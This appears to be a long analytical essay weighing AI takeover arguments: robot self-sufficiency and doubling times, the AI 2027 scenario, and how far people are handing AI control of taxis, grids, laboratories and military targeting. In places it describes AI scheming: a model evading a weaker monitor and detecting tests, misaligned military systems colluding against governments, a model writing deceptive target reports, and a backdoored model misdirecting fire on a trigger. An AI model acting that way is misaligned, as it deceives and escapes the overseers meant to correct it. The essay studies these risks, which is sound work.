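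Lee also finds a tension within the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't control AI because they grow it rather than design it, and they compare this to evolution, in which "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee replies that organisms, wars and elections are complex in the same way, so even a superintelligence would have to test its ideas in the real world, which is slow and error-prone. This isn't quite a contradiction, because people can use things they can't fully predict. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But they needed many harvests, and an estimate of one week doesn't allow time for even one.

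In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions the premise that individual intelligence gave humans control. She argues that human power comes largely from societies and tools. A person who grew up alone in a forest, with no language or equipment, would have little more power than a chimpanzee. AI systems get part of this inheritance because they learn from what people have written and can work together in large numbers. But ships, power stations and chip factories belong to people, so an AI system would have to be given this equipment, seize it or build its own.

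### People would have AI too

Grace and Lee both stress that people facing an AI system would have AI help of their own. Someone playing against a chess program can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance of winning. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the best people, and rival companies to catch up within months. Developers could also give copies of the same model different aims and use them for defense. The outcome then depends on how far the best AI can outdo people helped by the second-best AI. Lee concedes that a system that could master DNA in a week might get far enough ahead to win.

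*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this point to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. It argues that in a world where AI can invent devastating weapons, people would also have much better technology to defend themselves.

The scenario illustrates how the defense could fail. OpenBrain uses one model, Agent-3, to monitor a stronger one, Agent-4. Agent-3 can't follow the internal language in which Agent-4 thinks, and Agent-4 detects when it is being tested. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind, but by September 2027 OpenBrain's AI makes a year's worth of progress in its methods every week, so two months amount to nearly nine years of progress. Lee's defense therefore needs helpers that are loyal and not too far behind. It is strong if AI improves steadily, but much weaker if AI research sets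 off an intelligence explosion in one company.

### Why would an AI without people need its own industry?

AI runs on chips that wear out and on electricity from power stations that need repairs. If every human died tomorrow, today's models would stop working soon afterward. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when this will change. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing its own population without any human labor, physical or mental. Such an AI would have to maintain its power plants, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon and the silicon into chips, and repair the machines that do all this.

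This requirement applies to any AI system that wants to outlive humanity. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that a system which killed everyone too early would destroy itself. Building the necessary industry by ordinary means would be hard to hide, so people would have a chance to attack it before it was complete. An AI that took over but kept people alive and working would not need to be self-sufficient, since people could keep running the mines and power stations under its control.

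Cotra guesses that the current AI population could not continue without the work of tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of this work and track the number, because if AI came to need only thousands of people rather than a million, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough to sustain it. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low for a long time. Robots may do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and the same is true of work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests all over the world.

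Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that it is their brains more than their bodies, as it was with self-driving cars. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports this view, arguing that a system able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could operate machinery as well. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal after a cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. He once expected Starship's sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon because they already worked, but six years later they were still far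 from that, though the company had grown a lot.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this kind of work, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. A capable enough system could also relearn a task by trial and error, doing it badly at first. Her reply is strongest for chip factories, where automation would be very profitable. It is less convincing for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on, unless general-purpose robots become cheap enough to use everywhere.

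### How fast could robots multiply?

Going from 1 million robots to 1 billion takes about 10 doublings, which is 10 years at one doubling a year or 2.5 years at one every three months.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how quickly robots could double in number once they can make more robots without human help. "Robots" here includes the machines and factories that go with them. The estimate assumes today's physical technology, directed by unlimited cheap AI.

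One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers had physical capital worth about twice their output for the year. If all that output had consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could make this doubling two to four times faster.

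The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost covers only the robot's share of an existing factory, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories within weeks. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, though savings on human office work might reduce it to about one year.

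Both results are uncertain, and the note's own estimate varies between about a year and "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

Growth could also speed up, because industries learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots become twice as easy to make, their numbers can grow twice as fast. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects this to happen after every one to five doublings. The table shows what that would mean for growth from 1 million robots to 1 billion.

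| Doubling time | Years to reach 1 billion robots |
|---|---|
| Always one year | 10 |
| One year at first, halving after every five doublings | 7.5 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 |
| Always three months | 2.5 |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 |

A million is a generous starting point for humanoid robots, since the world had made fewer than 100,000 of them by May 2025. Starting from 100,000 would add more than three doublings, and these would come at the beginning, when growth is slowest.

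Growth could continue for a long time before energy limited it. By Forethought's calculation, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if they used as little energy as human bodies. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest doubling time that technology might eventually achieve. The equipment that improves most slowly would limit growth sooner. If robots became cheap but the machines that make their chips did not, chip production would limit how fast the number of robots could grow.

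Production could also rise before robots take over physical work. AI could guide workers through cameras and earpieces and reorganize their firms, and former office workers could take manual jobs. Forethought guesses that these changes together might raise physical output about tenfold. The increase depends on people following the AI's directions, and Lee hopes they would refuse.

Lee is less pessimistic about how fast robot numbers could grow than his 50-year forecast suggests. He thinks going from a robot as capable as a human to 100 million or a billion cheap and reliable ones would take 10 to 20 years. If production began with a thousand robots, their number would double every six to fourteen months, which is close to Forethought's estimate. His forecast is much later than Cotra's largely because he expects a long wait for the first robot that capable.

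### Could the takeover in AI 2027 happen by 2030?

*AI 2027* has one ending in which the United States and China race to build stronger AI. The first superintelligence appears in December 2027, and in mid-2030 a system called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its expansion. By then it needs a great deal of physical equipment:

- robots and factories that can run an economy without people
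- mines, chip plants and power stations to supply them
- factories and solar panels spreading over the prairies and icecaps
- biological weapons, and drones to kill the survivors
- robots that can scan the brains of the dead.

If a million robots exist in December 2027 and Consensus-1 needs about a billion by mid-2030, the scenario requires the number to double ten times in two and a half years, or once a quarter on average. That is near the fastest growth that Forethought's figures allow. With a first doubling time of one year and the middle rate of learning, the number of robots would reach a billion in 2033.

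Kaveh argues that an AI system could neither move so much material in time nor prepare an attack on the whole world without somebody noticing. The plot of *AI 2027* partly answers the second objection. By 2029 people have become obsolete and live on generous incomes from the robot economy. They know that the AI could overpower them, but they trust it more with every week that passes without treachery. Factories can therefore be built openly, with people's consent, and Consensus-1 has to hide only the weapons. This makes the story more plausible, but also makes it depend on people giving AI control of industry for years. Consent does less to answer the objection about materials, because it doesn't speed up transport.

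The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since revised its forecasts. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that in November the group predicted AI would be able to match an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027. In the scenario this happens in August of that year. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that the automation of AI research is ahead of the scenario's schedule, and thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. These forecasts make the software half of the scenario look more plausible than many critics expected. They are little evidence about the industrial half, which would still have to fit into about two and a half years.

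### How far can thinking replace experiments?

The programmer George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, lists delays that would remain even if thinking took no time. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he describes suppliers who ship the wrong part and chips that warp in the oven. A boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make, with people "barely in the loop". An AI system that had to test each chip before designing the next would get about four attempts a year.

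The time a project spends on things other than thinking limits how much faster thinking can speed it up. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and AI thinks s times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. As s grows, this approaches 1 / (1 − p). The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. If half of that time was spent on thinking, infinitely fast thinking would cut it to seven and a half years. If the share was nine tenths, the project would take eighteen months.

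But p isn't fixed, because a better thinker may need fewer experiments. It can choose more informative ones, run many at once, or replace some with calculation. For example, working out a protein's structure used to take biologists months or years of laboratory work, and an AI model can now often predict it in minutes. The model learned to do this from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. Thinking can replace a lot of physical work when such data exist, but otherwise somebody has to collect the data first.

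*AI 2027* also allows for this limit. In its scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which gives it as much thinking as 15 million human researchers. OpenBrain's methods improve only about 50 times as fast as before, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. These software experiments need no ships or steel, so physical technology would probably gain even less from extra thinking.

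Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all this about ordinary industry if a superintelligence can find a shortcut around it. Cotra can imagine such a shortcut, in which AI directs people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability. Some bacteria double within hours, so such machines can exist, but this doesn't show that anyone could design new ones to build chips or power stations without years of failed attempts. Lee thinks a technology this different might take decades.

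Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, marks the upper end of this disagreement in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He asks how long after human-level AI there will be a system that could achieve a century of technological progress in one year, if it had independent control of resources like labs and factories. That year does not include the time a system with only an internet connection would need to gain control of those resources. A system that people had already put in charge of them could start its experiments on the first day.

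## Are people handing AI control of machines and infrastructure?

An AI system attempting a takeover would have less to seize if people had already put AI in charge of vehicles, factories and power stations, and people have several reasons to do so.

### Why would people hand over control?

The simplest reason to give AI control of machines is cost. A taxi driver can drive only one car at a time. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The saving would disappear if a person had to approve every turn. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI in general loses most of the benefits of automation if people must review every action, so either the reviewers start approving actions without checking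 them or a less careful competitor wins the business.

Some decisions also have to be made faster than people can make them. When a power line fails, protective equipment has to disconnect it within a fraction of a second. Driving allows more time, but still too little for someone far away to control the car. A message between a Waymo car and an assistant abroad typically takes a quarter of a second each way. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels about 15 meters during the round trip, even if the assistant replies instantly. The software therefore has to do the driving, even when people help it.

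Competition adds to both pressures, since a firm that keeps people in control may lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often raced to cut corners on safety, for example in mining, meatpacking and steamboats. They think this happened because other people bore the cost of the accidents, and that the races ended when regulation made companies bear it themselves.

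The pressure to hand over control grows if AI makes better decisions than people do. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people will then find it illogical to decide for themselves when that gives worse results, and that institutions will start to resist human decisions. An insurer, for instance, might charge extra for a car with a human driver. This could happen even if the AI served people's interests perfectly.

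### Does defense against AI deepen dependence on it?

People may also need AI to protect them from other people's AI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can already find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. If AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors may need AI to spot it. If AI produces propaganda that could persuade anyone of almost anything, people may need AI to filter what they read. If intelligent drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, preventing murder may take police drones and AI surveillance. Eventually every country's military would depend entirely on AI to defend the country against other militaries.

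Each of these steps makes sense for the people who take it, but together they make the handover harder to reverse. A country that switched off its defensive AI would be exposed to every country that hadn't. Cotra adds that developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, which could give the systems similar incentives to undermine human control. Misaligned American and Chinese military systems might cooperate against both governments.

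She thinks the situation would be precarious even without misalignment. If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead of its rivals, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Her remedies include making companies sell any model they use internally. She would also make them train models to obey the law rather than the company, and have outsiders check that they comply.

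The argument is strongest for drones and armies, where defense requires moving things quickly. It is weaker evidence about physical control in the other examples, because AI can find a flaw in a program and leave the repair to an engineer. Some defenses against fast machines are also simple, and don't have to be cleverer than the machines they stop. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

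### Will safety slow the handover?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection.

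Real-world practice is also slow when errors are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to limit how fast they expanded each round of testing. Organizations change slowly too. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI takes over tasks, a growing share of human work will be controlling it. People would specify what they want, monitor the results and step in when necessary. Factory workers already do something similar when they program robots and respond to breakdowns. For the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as parts of nuclear reactor control, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool and leave people in charge of the whole plant. Other safeguards include giving a system only the access it needs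 and designing machines to fail safely.

They admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the errors of poorly controlled AI to make this bad business. That is a good reason to expect firms to be cautious with unreliable systems. This incentive offers much less protection against a misaligned system that works well, because the firm using it would see no errors until it was too late.

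*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. This is a fair reply to the essay's title, although a slow change would give people more time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor's larger omission is military AI, which provides Cotra's best examples. They could be right about hospitals and taxis while Cotra is right about armies.

### Driverless taxis

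Driverless taxis are a good test of both views, because they are dangerous and closely regulated but could save a great deal of labor. Sherwood News' *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in 2026. Waymo announced the second figure in late March, so rides had doubled about every seven months. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) had set a target of a million a week by the end of 2026, but that November the company still reported only that it provided more than half a million.

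The service has grown more than the unchanged announcement suggests. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the fleet grew from 3,871 cars in June to 4,488 in November. Weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, a pace at which they would double in about ten months. The cars drive some of these miles without passengers, so rides may have grown more slowly.

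The system in control can do little besides drive a car through public streets, but a car can kill people. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. There were 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo made the comparison itself, though it used public crash reports so that other researchers could replicate it. The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars have had some of their most worrying failures.

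On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

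### Who can stop a driverless taxi?

Waymo's remote assistants have limited control over its cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. The driving software sends them a question when it encounters something it can't resolve, and it can reject their answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car. Tesla's assistants can take over and drive, but at no more than 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

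This arrangement depends on the software detecting when it needs help. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says that in an earlier set of construction-zone incidents, the cars sometimes failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If a car doesn't recognize a construction zone, nothing about the zone would prompt it to ask an assistant for help.

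The human assistants can also be wrong. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often assistants help the cars, so outsiders can't tell how much of the driving depends on people.

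Regulators have a much stronger veto. California's freeway ban took effect within a week of the incidents that prompted it. Before lifting it, the state wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Regulators can also slow expansion. Waymo asked in January 2026 to serve more of California and use a new vehicle, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the request in August. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new rules that increased oversight and enforcement but also allowed heavy driverless vehicles onto the state's roads.

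Waymo can change every car at once because it owns the fleet and controls the software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in November that each covered all 4,488 cars. Waymo had fixed one problem, a failure to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, before it filed the recall. For the other, cars entering closed lanes in construction zones, its temporary remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. It had already paused freeway trips in May because of the same problem and resumed them later in the year. The cars then entered closed lanes at least 11 more times in October and November. Waymo could take the cars off freeways quickly, but it struggled to correct the system well enough to put them back.

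Central control also lets many cars fail together. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. China then stopped issuing new licenses, so companies could no longer add cars to their fleets or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

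This was a pause in growth rather than a retreat. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, says the company's taxi service had reached 30 cities by October, including some where it was only testing. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometers autonomously in the quarter, or 1.6 million miles a week.

For now, the handover of taxis to AI can be reversed because cities still have plenty of human drivers. Reversing it will become harder if those drivers find other work. A good safety record also makes a reversal harder for regulators to justify. If Waymo's figures are right, average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance.

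### Factory and humanoid robots

Factories handed physical work to machines long before modern AI. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most of them repeat movements programmed by an engineer. They can lift heavy parts and injure anyone who gets in the way, but they usually stand in one place, behind a barrier and with an emergency stop nearby. The robot count indicates how much equipment software can move, but it is weak evidence of how many decisions people have given to AI.

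Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, and there are far fewer of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Some do useful work without help. The American company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina by November 2025. This was one well-defined job in a factory where staff could stop the robots and do the job themselves, so the handover was easy to revoke. Homes are less predictable, and when the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

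General-purpose models could make robots more flexible by choosing what to do while narrower software handles the movements. Andon Labs tested how well models make those choices in *Butter-Bench* (2025). Models had to direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of delivering butter in an office, which included finding the right package, noticing whether the recipient had moved, and waiting for confirmation that the recipient had taken the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people directing the same robot averaged 95%. The robot needed no hands, so the models failed mainly at planning routes and understanding the situation, which shows that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still get lost in an office. Those models are now more than a year old, and AI has improved enough since then that 40% is a poor guide to what the latest ones could do.

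### Power grids and industrial control

Electrical grids have long relied on automatic control. Supply has to match demand constantly, so computers adjust the output of power stations every few seconds. Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment without human approval. These systems control enough power to black out a region, but they mostly follow fixed rules that engineers can write down and test, and operators can override many of the slower actions. Modern AI has a smaller role, mainly forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms.

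An AI system that gives advice can later be given control. Google used AI to recommend settings for the cooling systems in its data centers, and staff decided whether to apply them. The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and in 2018 Google announced that it had let the system apply the settings itself. The system was narrow, a separate local controller checked each action against safety limits, and operators could leave AI control at any time. But once people accept nearly every recommendation, approving them starts to look like wasted work, and that could happen at a power station as easily as at a data center.

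Official guidance urges more caution with general-purpose models. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as a water plant's pumps. The guidance advises operators to keep a human in the loop for important decisions and to make sure the plant can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. It warns that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such plants, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run the equipment without it. The guidance isn't law, so a company under enough pressure to cut costs could ignore it.

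### Automated laboratories

Laboratories have gone further in letting general-purpose models direct physical equipment. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, expects powerful AI to act on the world partly in this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines AI that has no body but controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

In an early example from 2023, described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a machine that measures and mixes liquids. Given an instruction in plain English, the system looked up how to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction, wrote the code to run the machine, and corrected its own mistakes. People moved the sample plates between devices by hand but made none of the decisions.

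The scale has grown quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The model chose experiments and analyzed the results to choose the next ones. Software checked that the equipment could run each design, and people supplied the materials.

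Such a model can move small amounts of liquid inside one building. The handover is easy to reverse today, because the owners can veto an experiment, stop the machines or refuse to restock them, and scientists can return to doing the work themselves. But small volumes don't guarantee safety, since a tiny sample of the wrong organism could do enormous harm. The risk depends largely on which materials the laboratory keeps and who checks the designs.

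### Where the line is now

People have given narrow systems full control of some dangerous machines. Waymo's software drives without waiting for approval, and grid equipment acts faster than a person could approve its actions. General-purpose models directly control equipment mainly where people can confine it, such as in laboratories and robot tests. In power stations and other critical plants, operators mostly use these models for advice, if they use them at all. This is some way from the takeover scenarios in which one general system runs the factories, the power supply and the transport between them.

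People have handed over control at very different speeds. Google's cooling system went from advising to acting in about two years. Driverless taxis took decades to arrive, and then their rides grew tenfold in less than two years. But Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 6 million miles a week are still only roughly one mile in every 10,000. For Waymo's cars to drive half of all miles, their mileage would have to double about 12 times. That would take seven years at Waymo's growth rate up to March 2026, or ten at its more recent rate, though growth usually slows well before a product is everywhere.

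These speeds support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that caution delays adoption, but they also show that a delay can end quickly once a system works. A move from narrow systems to general-purpose models would matter more for takeover arguments, and it might not require new vehicles or power lines. If software already controls the equipment, its owner could make the switch with an update.

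## Are armed forces handing AI control of weapons?

An AI system would not need to capture an arsenal if armies had already built it into their weapons and chain of command, as Khursheed (2026) argues in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The point matters more for armies than for taxis or power stations, because people would rely on armies to stop a takeover by force.

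An army can give AI control of a weapon, for instance by letting a drone choose its target, or use AI in the command post to sift intelligence and propose targets. So far, general-purpose models have been adopted much more in command posts than in weapons.

### What can drones do by themselves?

The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some weapons have met this definition for decades. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would often react too slowly. These guns protect one ship against fast objects flying toward it, and the crew can switch them off.

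Most drones don't meet the definition. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, writes that pilots still fly most of the drones that count as "AI-enabled", and that the AI in them is narrow. Somebody has to switch on a small drone by hand before its pilot can steer it through a camera, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. An AI system that broke into the software would still need people to do these jobs.

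Narrow AI often takes over only for the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone into it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the software can still finish the attack, but nobody can call the drone back. Ukrainian companies build these semi-autonomous targeting systems, and operators use them at the front, according to Military Times. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that need constant manual control.

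*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists more ambitious systems in the air, on land and at sea that use AI to pick targets or coordinate in real time, including drone swarms. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still controlled most drones remotely. He expects the shift to autonomy to take decades. He thinks the big change will come when a swarm can coordinate to attack from several directions at once and react to the enemy faster than any human staff could.

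### AI in the command post

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence for American commanders and recommends targets. In early 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and Military Times reports that AI targeting software generated hundreds of the target coordinates. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* describes Anthropic's model Claude as central to the opening strikes.

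One of the targets was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) says the likely cause was outdated data in the system. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) that humans, not AI, were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Both accounts can be true if people let a record go out of date and a fast targeting process carried their mistake through to a strike.

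Checking the targets AI picks takes labor that armies may not have. Ten minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets comes to 167 hours, or seven people working for 24 hours. Seven is few for a military of two million, but the reviewers need the right skills. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven in its early years, as calling targeting a "moribund" career. By 2017 he could barely find people for the work. In this case the skills were scarce before AI arrived, which made the software more attractive and harder to check. Shanahan also thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

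Israel's war in Gaza raised the same worry. Keating cites a *+972 Magazine* report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes the report.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

People can approve every step and still act on a machine's mistake, as a near miss during the Iran war shows. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes what happened. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with a warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military planes took off.

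Officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the false finding, according to TechSpot. Officials called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

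CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government version.

No weapon in this story was autonomous. Commanders decided to intercept the ship, and people would have boarded it. But the commanders' information about the cargo came from a chatbot, so their authority to say no did little good until somebody checked the evidence.

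Suppose that a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong and that human reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors. The share of cases that go wrong anyway is

e × (1 − c)

If the system proposes 1,000 targets and *e* is 10%, 100 targets are wrong. Reviewers let 10 of these through if they catch nine errors in ten, and 90 if they catch one in ten. Extra reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. Three reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors would let 12 or 13 through, but if all three read the same summary and miss the same errors, 50 get through. The report about the ship got past many readers who had only the summary.

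Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it hasn't flagged, lowers *c* further. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

A hallucination is also an easier problem than deliberate deception. The chatbot had no plan, and officials found its mistake as soon as they checked. A misaligned model whose goals favored a strike could write a report that fits the other evidence its readers were likely to consult. An enemy could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but directs fire at friendly forces when a particular signal appears, as IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes. In these ways, a model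 could influence how people use weapons without physically controlling any.

### What do the rules require?

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them, but some weapons are exempt, including automatic defenses such as the ships' guns.

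On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable, and gave it 90 days to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress because it is the department's own policy, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It points out that autonomy is most useful where communications fail or decisions must be fast, which are also the conditions where AI is most fragile and no person can step in.

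Companies can also set limits, as Anthropic tried to do in contract negotiations with the Pentagon. It refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight of targeting and firing. *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, insisted on access for "any lawful purpose". Since American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, those terms would have allowed both the weapons and a later loosening of the directive.

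Trump then announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon had previously used only for foreign adversaries, according to Firstpost. Anthropic sued in two federal courts on March 9. By May a judge in San Francisco had temporarily barred the government from enforcing the ban on Claude, and the company's other case had reached an appeals court in Washington.

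According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), US forces used Claude in an attack on Iran within hours of Trump announcing the ban. This shows that an order to stop using a model takes effect only when a replacement is ready, which could matter a great deal if the order were given because the model had become dangerous. It is little evidence that the Pentagon can't do without Claude, because no large organization could replace software that quickly.

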